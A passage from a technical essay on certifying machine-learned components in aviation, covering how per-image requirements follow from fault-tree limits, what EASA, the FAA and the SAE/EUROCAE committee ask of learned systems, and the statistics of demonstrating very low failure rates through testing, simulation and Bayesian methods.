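The third option starts from the failure condition and works down to the network. In Pai's taxiing example, the network reports whether each camera image contains a "No Entry" sign. Ordinary code then confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of 12 images. Pilots also watch for signs themselves, so a missing alert is a minor condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

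The size of the 12-image window depends on the aircraft's speed and stopping distance. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the network has to detect signs from 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm the sign.

Pai derives the network's requirement as follows:

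1. The fault tree allows the learned component to miss a sign with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight meets two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴.
2. The code confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images show it. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more images.
3. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in 7 or more is the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*). C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12.
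4. This sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves some margin and gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. Developers don't have to reach an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per image, and they get a target they can check after each round of training.

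Pai gives the halved limit per taxi operation and in places per flight, but it makes most sense as a limit per sign, because the halving accounts for two signs on each flight. The acceptable miss rate per image also depends on the statistical formula. An earlier analysis of the same system used a different formula and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image, with 5 detections enough to confirm a sign. By Pai's formula, a system with those values would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

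The derivation assumes that misses are independent, although the 12 images come from little more than a second of video. Pai acknowledges that the assumption is false but argues that it is acceptable for setting requirements, as long as engineers don't also use it to show that the network meets them. To show that, they need realistic, correlated sequences of images.

Pai also argues that the derived requirements are the minimum needed, and that any network verified to meet them will meet the safety limit. Meeting the per-image requirement alone does not ensure this. Suppose one sign in ten is so dirty that the network misses it in all 12 images, and the network never misses a clean sign. The network misses 1 image in 10, exactly as allowed, but the system also misses 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit. Testing whole sequences against the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is essential because it would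 reveal this failure, and the per-image figure is only a development target.

Pai's example covers only missed signs. It assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like a "No Entry" sign, and Pai says that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. Pai leaves networks that output a quantity instead of a yes or no for future work. A drogue network is one of these because it outputs a position, and its most dangerous error is a wrong position reported with high confidence.

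Even so, keeping the probability with the aircraft function is the best of the three options. It makes engineers define the harmful event before they choose a metric, and it takes account of any other equipment that catches the network's mistakes, such as a monitor. Once engineers have derived a requirement, they still have to estimate how often the network causes the harmful event over a realistic usage profile, as they would for a sensor. Similarly, when a safety assessment has to be quantitative, EASA's 2024 guidance, as quoted by Dalla Corte, calls for performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of how often the component's failure modes occur.

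### What to state along with the number

A claim such as "the drogue network has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴" has no clear meaning until the engineer adds six things:

| What to state | Invented example for the drogue network |
|---|---|
| Harmful error | Position more than half a metre off for ten images in a row, without a warning |
| Unit of exposure | One refuelling attempt |
| Operational design domain | Two named tanker types, in daylight, with the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon |
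| Usage profile | Share of attempts with each tanker and in each kind of light and weather, from fleet records |
| Frozen version | Version 4.2, as converted for the aircraft's processor |
| Confidence | 95 percent confidence that the true probability is no higher |

The domain may be the hardest to get right. EASA expects developers to define one, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system's operation into requirements for the learned component. Engineers can easily list height, speed and time of day, but they may not think of a wet hose that reflects the tanker's lights. The tests will probably leave out any condition that isn't on the list.

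The usage profile is partly a forecast, because a new aircraft has no service record and the Navy may change how it uses the aircraft. Reporting a separate failure probability for each important condition, as well as the average, is safer. An authority can then recalculate the average if usage changes, or forbid operation in the worst condition. Dalla Corte similarly proposes one limit on the overall exceedance rate and another on the rate in the most difficult conditions. For a major failure, the limits are 5 percent overall, less a margin for poorer performance on new data, and 7.5 percent in the difficult conditions.

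The failure probability applies only to the version the team tested, so a retrained network needs its own estimate. A network that kept learning in flight would have no fixed version to test. EASA's proposed rules would prevent continuous learning in safety-related systems, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

Finally, the engineer has to say whether the probability is a frequency, estimated by counting failures in many attempts, or a degree of belief, which also draws on simulation, analysis and judgement. Delseny and colleagues think degrees of belief are more suitable for very rare events, which nobody can observe often enough to count, and they want every assessment to state which kind of probability it uses. An official asked to accept a risk of 10⁻⁶ per attempt should know whether the engineers counted failures in millions of attempts or flew 200 attempts and relied on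 a model for the rest.

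## What civil authorities and standards bodies ask of learned components

By autumn 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA had a binding rule specific to learned components in aircraft. EASA has guidance and a proposed regulation, SAE International and EUROCAE have a draft standard, and the FAA settles each case with the applicant. All of them expect developers to measure how well a network performs. They disagree about how far evidence of careful development can substitute for that measurement, and none has an agreed way to approve a network whose mistakes could be catastrophic. Their documents don't bind the US Navy, though Navy engineers have drawn on EASA's process in the refuelling case.

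### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper gives an early view of what EASA may expect from applicants, but following it does not guarantee approval. The paper's objectives take effect in a project when EASA writes them into a *certification review item*, a document on one certification question for one applicant. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules do not cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

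EASA sorts applications by how much authority a person keeps. At Level 1, the system informs or advises a person, who takes every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely (3A) or is not involved (3B). Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2. A drogue network that guides an aircraft with no human in or on the loop would be Level 3B.

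The paper deals mainly with supervised learning, in which developers supply the right answer for each training example. At first, EASA will accept unsupervised learning, which works without those answers, only at assurance level D. The paper leaves reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for a later issue. EASA says it excludes levels A and B because it has little operational experience with its guidance and because nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels.

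EASA also treats a model and the conventional software that prepares its input and processes its output as one package, an *AI/ML constituent*, and does not allow designers to lower the assurance level of individual items inside it. This restriction can affect designs that combine several networks. Dmitriev and colleagues justified level C for their sign reader by running two level D networks with a monitor. EASA's restriction would rule out that argument if all three were in one constituent.

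EASA still requires the ordinary safety assessment, so each failure condition keeps its maximum probability. For the trained model, EASA also requires developers to choose performance metrics, measure them on independent data, and give a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. When the safety assessment has to be quantitative, it also uses these metrics.

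EASA began turning the guidance into rules in November 2025 with notice of proposed amendment 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, and public comments closed in March 2026. In September EASA had not yet answered them. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. Ryan still described that notice as a future step.

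In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper (EASA, 2026), with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit logic and knowledge, and Level 3. An uncrewed aircraft that refuels on its own would therefore fall within EASA's guidance for the first time. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA also proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. A network that locates the drogue would not qualify if its error could destroy a tanker. The draft also provides for "shadow operations", which may be more useful to the Navy. A network could calculate drogue positions during ordinary crewed refuelling without steering anything, and engineers could count its dangerous errors per approach.

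### Learning assurance, step by step

*Learning assurance* consists of planned activities on data, training and testing that justify confidence in a learned component. EASA wants these activities to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs as required on new inputs. EASA (2026) holds that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it, so inspecting the finished software is not enough.

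Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming up the right. Learning assurance adds another V, which makes a W. Developers specify, train and verify the model in the first V, then build it into the aircraft's equipment and verify it again in the second. EASA and the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee use much the same sequence. For the drogue network, it would run as follows:

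1. *Requirements.* System engineers state what the network must do, the operational design domain and the performance it has to reach, such as a position within half a metre on a given share of approaches. Reviewers check that these statements are complete and agree with the safety assessment. The evidence is the reviewed requirements and the record that links them to failure conditions.
2. *Data.* The team specifies which images it needs, collects and labels them, and divides them into sets for training, tuning and final testing. This step yields data-quality requirements, checks on the labels, a log of where each image came from, and an analysis of how well the images cover the domain. A count of images by sun angle would expose missing low-sun cases.
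3. *Training.* Developers record the network's design, the learning algorithm, the settings and the software they used, so that an auditor can trace how they produced a particular version. If they want credit for the training tools, they also have to qualify them, which means showing that the tools are trustworthy. EASA prefers to rely on the tools as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. The evidence is the training record and the frozen model itself.
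4. *Verification of the trained model.* Testers run the model on images that played no part in training, then on images with noise and other small disturbances. They report its performance, its robustness and the generalisation bound. The numbers that describe the model first appear here.
5. *Implementation.* Programmers convert the model for the aircraft's processor. They document every transformation, such as rounding the parameters, and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. Ordinary standards such as DO-178C still apply to the code, which yields the usual software evidence.
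6. *Verification on the target hardware.* The team tests the converted model on the processor that will fly and compares the results with those of step 4. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that checking the individual software and hardware items can't establish this match, so engineers have to assess it after integration. If the manufacturer later changes the processor, an impact analysis must identify which steps to repeat.

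NASA researchers drew up a similar list to help the FAA write guidance. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) counts a document as evidence only if it comes with a statement of fact that others can verify. A folder of test results would qualify only with a statement such as "the error exceeded half a metre on 3 of 2,000 approaches".

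The NASA team wants developers to report the model's performance during training, after training, and after converting it to run on the aircraft. It also wants evidence that the component does not contribute to aircraft-level failure conditions, and that the data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate. The recommendations have no legal force and cover only networks that developers train with supervised learning and do not change after deployment. They do not specify how much evidence is enough for a given severity, so an engineer could collect all the recommended evidence without knowing whether the drogue network was good enough to fly.

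*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies EASA's objectives to the design of a real system, ADIMA, which automatically identifies peripheral devices connected to an aircraft's shared computers. The same approach could be used for cabin lighting (level D) or emergency lighting (level A). The team followed EASA's development process and met its key objectives, but many of the other objectives did not apply because EASA had designed them around a human user.

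That mismatch matters for autonomous refuelling because Issue 2 calls for developers to explain a system's output to its end user and to plan how people and the system will work together, but a drogue network with no human in or on the loop has no end user during the approach. Luettig and colleagues also found that EASA sets objectives without detailed instructions for meeting them. They list the sufficiency of verification and the quantification of uncertainty among the unsolved research questions, and both are directly relevant to a failure probability.

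### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write an industry standard. Its first product was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns about how existing standards fall short. SAE will publish the standard as ARP6983, and EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324.

The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, gave a target date of June 2026 after the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans a mid-2027 release of supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning.

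The first edition will apply to airborne and air traffic control equipment, and to crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It covers supervised learning only, forbids learning in service, and leaves out information security and human factors. Developers still have to carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if that assessment results in airborne assurance level A or B. After publication, the FAA and EASA would still have to recognise the standard in their own guidance, as they did with DO-178C, before it became an accepted route to certification.

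The committee requires the component to meet numerical performance thresholds and stay within acceptable errors, both of which engineers set at the system level. But it states that a deployed model "is software and is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It treats the supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, as subject to random failures. A fault tree would therefore include a failure rate for the drogue camera but not for the qualified network.

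### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's August 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out a strategy but no detailed certification rules. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the agency wants to use its existing processes wherever they work and to start with functions whose failure would do little harm. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting in service, and will consider learned systems first. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because designers and developers remain accountable for what a system does.

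When the existing rules leave a question open, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an *issue paper*, which records the agreed means of compliance. For its cruising-altitude network, Collins Aerospace began by submitting descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its data and training, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The resulting agreement covers that network in several types of approved equipment, but does not give other applicants a general rule.

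In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements:

- *Precision* is how closely the model's output matches the correct answers in the development data.
- *Behaviour* covers what the model outputs both inside and outside its operational design domain.
- *Expected error* is a statistical measure of the model's error when it makes predictions.
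- *Level of confidence* is a statistical assessment of how good its outputs are.
- *Sensitivity* is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- *Data completeness* is whether the data cover all the valid inputs.

Applicants would then show that the deployed system meets each requirement. Most of these characteristics are specified as numerical values that describe the finished model, but none of these values is a failure rate per flight hour.

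### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are considering a more flexible approach, called the *overarching properties*, for software that does not fit existing standards. An applicant has to argue that a product has three properties. *Intent* means the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from the product. *Correctness* means the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means any part of the product not required by the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

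For a drogue network, intent would include choosing the right tolerance and domain, and correctness would include meeting that tolerance. Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can pick out an unneeded part of a network the way a reviewer could spot the forgotten rule about tanker 7.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examined how to assure the safety of a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the research, but the report is not FAA policy. The design has three cameras, each feeding a neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A flight management computer compares the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. The team assumed DAL A because wrong steering could be catastrophic.

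The example network is small. It reduces each image to 8 by 16 pixels, and its original developers trained it on about 179,000 simulated images from one runway. On test images, its average squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night. That measure combines errors in distance and angle, so it can't show how often the aircraft would leave the runway.

Paul and colleagues recognise that a learned model is expected to give some wrong answers, even to normal images. They still classify a wrong answer as a failure condition of the network if it could contribute to a failure at a higher level of the system. Because the network can't always detect its own errors, their argument for innocuity allows downstream equipment to handle them. In the example, the flight management computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

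Treating the wrong answer as a failure condition is sound, since it puts the network's mistakes into the safety assessment even when nothing has broken. The safeguard of comparing three networks is much weaker, because networks that share a weakness at night could all place the aircraft two metres too far left, and the computer would give no warning because they agreed. In the version with no human to take over, even a warning would not by itself keep the aircraft on the runway. The team presents the three-camera arrangement only as a simple illustration, and says it is hard to prove mathematically that every failure condition of such a system has been found.

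Luettig and colleagues also applied the overarching properties to ADIMA and found several *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim in a safety argument. This approach has a practical advantage over a checklist because engineers have to look for ways their own argument could fail.

### Can process evidence replace a measured rate?

The numbers in these documents describe different things:

| Source | Legal status | Highest airborne level | Number requested | What it describes |
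|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 2 | Guidance, applied by project | C | Performance metrics and generalisation bound | Trained model |
| SAE and EUROCAE draft | Unpublished | C | Performance thresholds | Learned component |
| FAA roadmap and meetings | Strategy, with agreements by project | D in the first accepted case | Expected error, confidence, sensitivity | Deployed model |
| Agogino and colleagues | Recommendations | Not set | Measured performance, with no pass mark | Model at three stages |
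| Paul and colleagues | Research | A, assumed for the study | None for the network | Not applicable |

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the SAE and EUROCAE draft focuses on how developers work and not enough on the artefact they deploy. The drafting committee calls its approach "performance-based", so the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, but they still differ on what an authority may conclude once a team has completed the process.

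Without process evidence, a measured failure rate can be badly wrong. Suppose a drogue network gives a dangerous position on 1 in 50 new approaches, but never on approaches that supplied its training images. If half of the test approaches also supplied training images, the team will measure a rate of 1 in 100, half the true one. More testing with the same mixture would make the team more confident in the wrong answer. A log showing which approach each image came from would reveal the mistake.

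But good process evidence does not show how often a network will be dangerously wrong. Two teams could complete all six steps with equal care, yet one team's network could be dangerously wrong on 1 approach in 100 and the other's on 1 in 10,000. Only the networks' performance on suitable data would show the difference. The committee's word "correct" does not mean free of errors, because a model can meet a threshold that permits some. If the threshold allowed one dangerous position in 1,000 approaches, it would be wrong to enter the qualified network's failure probability as zero in a fault tree.

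The FAA is right to insist on measuring the deployed model, but its six characteristics do not provide a failure probability. Expected error does not show how often dangerous errors occur, and sensitivity to small changes is little evidence of how the model will handle an unfamiliar drogue. Paul and colleagues leave open how to quantify a network's failure probability as engineers do for a traditional sensor.

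## Estimating a failure rate from tests

A test team's best possible result is a long run of refuelling attempts without a dangerous error. This result puts an upper limit on the network's failure probability, but doesn't show that the probability is zero. The limit depends on how many attempts the team made and whether they were independent.

### The limit from a clean run

Let *p* be the probability that the network is dangerously wrong on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about exp(−*np*) when *p* is small. The engineer looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

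exp(−*np*) = 0.05

*np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a network passes all *n* tests without a failure, the engineer can state with 95 percent confidence that its failure probability *p* is no higher than about 3/*n*. A network with a higher failure probability would pass all *n* tests less than one time in 20.

| Limit to show | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial per hour, day and night |
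|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A hundred aircraft flying without a break would still need 3,400 years to reach the last row.

Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) discusses the common practice of running a computer model of a plant 59 times, which covers 95 percent of possible outcomes with 95 percent confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. In the paper's example of a device in which only one state in 100 seriously exceeds a safety limit, 59 random runs would miss that state 55 percent of the time.

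Any failure during the test raises the limit. With one failure it is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*, so showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 or 6,300 attempts instead of 3,000. The network's true failure probability also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At 1 in 2,000, the network has a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure. At 1 in 30,000, the chance is 90 percent.

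### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written for NASA in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing a failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. If the program handled ten inputs a second, its failure probability per input could be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

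They also examined shortcuts, including extrapolating from a program's improvement as programmers remove its bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability had fallen from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

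Another shortcut is to run several versions and let them vote, which works only if the versions rarely fail together. Suppose each of three versions fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, and joint failures occur 10⁻⁵ times per hour. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low. A team with two drogue networks would face the same problem.

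Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and are quick to test. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A drogue network may have only one attempt per flight, but a real attempt takes minutes and requires a tanker, so only simulation could make the tests quick.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

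*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After watching the program run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the observer should therefore give even odds that it will run for another *t*₀ hours without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require the observer to watch a billion failure-free hours first. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must essentially believe in that figure before the test begins.

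In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini described two responses to these papers and rejected both. Some engineers wanted to give up failure probabilities for design faults altogether, and others cited the 1993 argument to defend certifying software without such probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand, on what testing can show. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

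In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether safety-critical software must be ultra reliable, but accepts that the failure-rate limits that testing can establish are not low enough for avionics.

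None of these replies changes the arithmetic. An extensive flight-test programme can show that a component meets a requirement of 1 failure in 1,000 attempts, and might be able to show 1 in 10,000. To show a much lower rate, the engineer needs evidence or assumptions beyond the flight tests.

### Why a million video frames are not a million trials

The derivation of 3/*n* multiplies the same probability *n* times, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Video frames from one approach are far from independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes why software failures cluster. Successive inputs trace a path through the set of possible inputs, and once the path enters a region where the software fails, it tends to stay there.

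At 600 frames per attempt, as in the illustrative case of ten wrong images in a row, a million frames come from about 1,667 attempts. A test with no failures then supports a limit of about 1.8 failures in 1,000 attempts, whereas an engineer who counted frames would report 3 in a million. Even 1,667 may overstate the number of independent trials if the aircraft made ten attempts on each sortie, behind the same tanker and in the same light. Counting sorties would leave 167 trials and a limit of about 1.8 percent.

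The runway detector built by Durand and colleagues had a certification test set of 3,488 real images from only nine flights. If a detector made no mistakes on such a set, counting images would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 9 in 10,000. Counting flights would give 28 percent (from the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/9), because 3/*n* is inaccurate for so few trials). The team didn't let images from the same landing appear in both the training and certification sets. This prevents a network from being tested on near-copies of its training images, but it doesn't increase the number of flights in the test.

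### Adding evidence from before the test

Before a test, a team usually has laboratory results, a development record and perhaps experience with an earlier version. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. The engineer uses the earlier evidence to choose a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and after the test gives more weight to the rates that make the results likely.

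Nobody can justify a complete prior, so *conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few beliefs that the engineer can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer.

In an example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor is 75 percent confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts 75 percent of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the remaining 25 percent just above 10⁻⁴. After *n* clean, independent trials, the assessor's confidence in the 10⁻⁴ limit is

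0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)^*n* / [0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)^*n* + 0.25(1 − 10⁻⁴)^*n*]

Starting from 75 percent confidence that the failure rate is ten times lower than required, a tester reaches 95 percent confidence in the required rate after about 20,500 trials. That is about a third fewer than the 30,000 needed under the 3/*n* rule, but someone must justify the initial 75 percent confidence.

If the assessor doubts that the trials are independent, more trials without a failure can lower confidence in the system. Suppose the assessor also assigns a 1 percent probability to the trials being positively correlated. In the worst case, one success guarantees all the rest, whatever the true failure rate. Confidence in the 10⁻⁴ limit then peaks at about 97.5 percent after 55,000 failure-free trials, and falls to 79 percent after 300,000 and 34 percent after 500,000.

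A system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ should fail about five times in 500,000 trials. If it doesn't fail at all, the test cases may be too easy, or the program that checks the answers may be missing failures. The test team should check for both problems before it asks for a lower failure-rate limit.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to the probability that software will handle the next *m* demands without failing. The paper points out that the most pessimistic prior depends on the claim being assessed. A prior that is conservative for the failure rate may not be conservative for the next 1,000 demands, so an engineer can't calculate one prior and reuse it for every claim.

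The strongest prior evidence would show that the software has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose experiments to validate a theory of certification in which development assurance gives confidence that aircraft software is free of faults, and failure-free flight tests give further assurance in case it is not. This approach suits a small conventional program, but not a drogue network with errors its developers have already counted.

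*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to learned components. It bases the prior on development evidence and strengthens it with operating data. Where the evidence is insufficient, the framework lets the operator accept the risk and reduce it through operating restrictions, much as NAVAIR does with an interim flight clearance. The prior is the weak point, because good development records do not show how often a network will make dangerous errors.

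### Simulation

In a simulation, the team supplies models of the tanker, hose, camera, weather and light, draws conditions from the usage profile, and runs the frozen network on the computed images. If one attempt takes a second of computer time, 1,000 computers can run 3 million attempts in 50 minutes and 3 billion in 35 days, so the number of trials is no longer the obstacle it was in 1993.

The result depends on the assumption that the network fails as often on simulated attempts as on real ones. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts had shifted to the test equipment and the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether each answer is right.

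Suppose a wet hose reflects the tanker's lights on 1 real attempt in 10,000, the network always fails when this happens, and the simulation leaves it out. Three billion simulated attempts without a failure would appear to support an upper limit of 10⁻⁹ on the failure probability, but the true probability would be at least 10⁻⁴. To show that such omissions affect fewer than 1 attempt in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 real attempts without encountering one. For this reason, Durand and colleagues want flight tests to validate any simulator, and they kept synthetic images out of their certification set.

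### Rare-event sampling

Most attempts take place in easy conditions and reveal little about the failure rate. *Importance sampling* tests difficult conditions more often than they occur in real use, then weights the results to correct for this. If condition *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in real use and probability *Q*(*x*) in testing, the team weights each failure in that condition by *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*).

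Suppose a network fails on 1 in 100 attempts in low sun and never otherwise, and low sun occurs on 1 attempt in 1,000. Its overall failure probability is 10⁻⁵, so random testing would need a million attempts to produce about ten failures. Testing only in low sun would produce about ten failures in 1,000 attempts. Multiplying the measured rate by 1/1,000 would then give the overall failure probability from a thousandth as many attempts.

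But the team has to know which conditions the failures occur in. If it also makes 1,000 attempts without a failure across all the other conditions, the upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions is still 3 in 1,000, or 300 times the estimate. The saving in tests depends on assuming that nothing dangerous happens in those other conditions.

The algorithm that Durand and colleagues used to search for runway-detector failures chooses the next test using the results so far. This relies on a milder assumption, that failures form regions which nearby results can reveal. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 against assuming this kind of continuity in software, because software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events. The assumption is more reasonable for a neural network, whose output often changes gradually with distance or sun angle.

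Even so, the published estimate used only 33 rounds of sampling. Thirty-three random points would have a 72 percent chance of missing a region that covers 1 percent of the domain, and a sampling algorithm does better only if results elsewhere lead it to that region. The team recommends repeating the chosen test points in real flights to check the simulator and the boundary between success and failure.

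### Extrapolating from large errors

A network that outputs a position produces near misses as well as failures. *Extreme-value theory* uses the largest errors observed to estimate how often still larger ones will occur. Above a high threshold *u*, the usual formula is

P(error > *u* + *z*) = P(error > *u*) × (1 + *ξz*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* sets how fast large errors become rarer, and the shape *ξ* determines whether they have a maximum size (*ξ* below zero) or a long tail (*ξ* above zero). When *ξ* is zero, the last factor becomes exp(−*z*/*σ*).

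In an invented test of 2,000 attempts, the worst error exceeds 10 centimetres on 100 of them, and half a metre would be dangerous. With *σ* at 5 centimetres, the estimate depends almost entirely on the shape:

| Shape *ξ* | Estimated probability of an error above half a metre |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ per attempt |
| 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ per attempt |
| 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per attempt |

A hundred large errors are enough to estimate the shape only to within about 0.2 either way, so the same data could fit all three rows. The method also assumes that the same process produces moderate and very large errors. The Daedalean system mistook a river for a runway, an error that no curve fitted to ordinary measurement errors would have predicted.

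### Why generalisation bounds are too loose

EASA asks for a generalisation bound, which limits how far performance may drop on new inputs. The bound is attractive because it requires no description of the network's failures, only independent examples from the same conditions as real use.

A standard bound takes account of how many different networks training could have produced, because with enough candidates one will fit the training data by luck. With *N* training examples and *H* possible networks, it holds with 95 percent confidence that

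true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln *H* + ln 20) / 2*N*]

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so ln *H* is about 22 million. With 28,000 training images, the square root is about 20. The bound therefore guarantees only that the error rate is at most 2,000 percent, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 percent.

Testing the frozen network on fresh data removes ln *H*, because only one network is then under test. The margin, which comes from a result called Hoeffding's inequality, becomes √(ln 20 / 2*N*). It is still far looser than the limit from a clean run:

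| Limit to show | Trials under the 3/*n* rule | Trials under Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Hoeffding's margin is wide because it must also hold for a network that fails half the time, whose results vary far more than those of a network that almost never fails. Tighter bounds exist, but no valid 95 percent upper limit based only on *n* trials without a failure can be lower than about 3/*n*. A network with a failure probability just under that value would still have a just over 5 percent chance of passing every trial, so the limit cannot exclude it.

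### Two methods that disturb the input

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a certificate, modelled on aviation practice, for AI systems. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. The developer then uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system meets the requirement. For a car's emergency-braking camera, the paper adopts the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and divides it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise.

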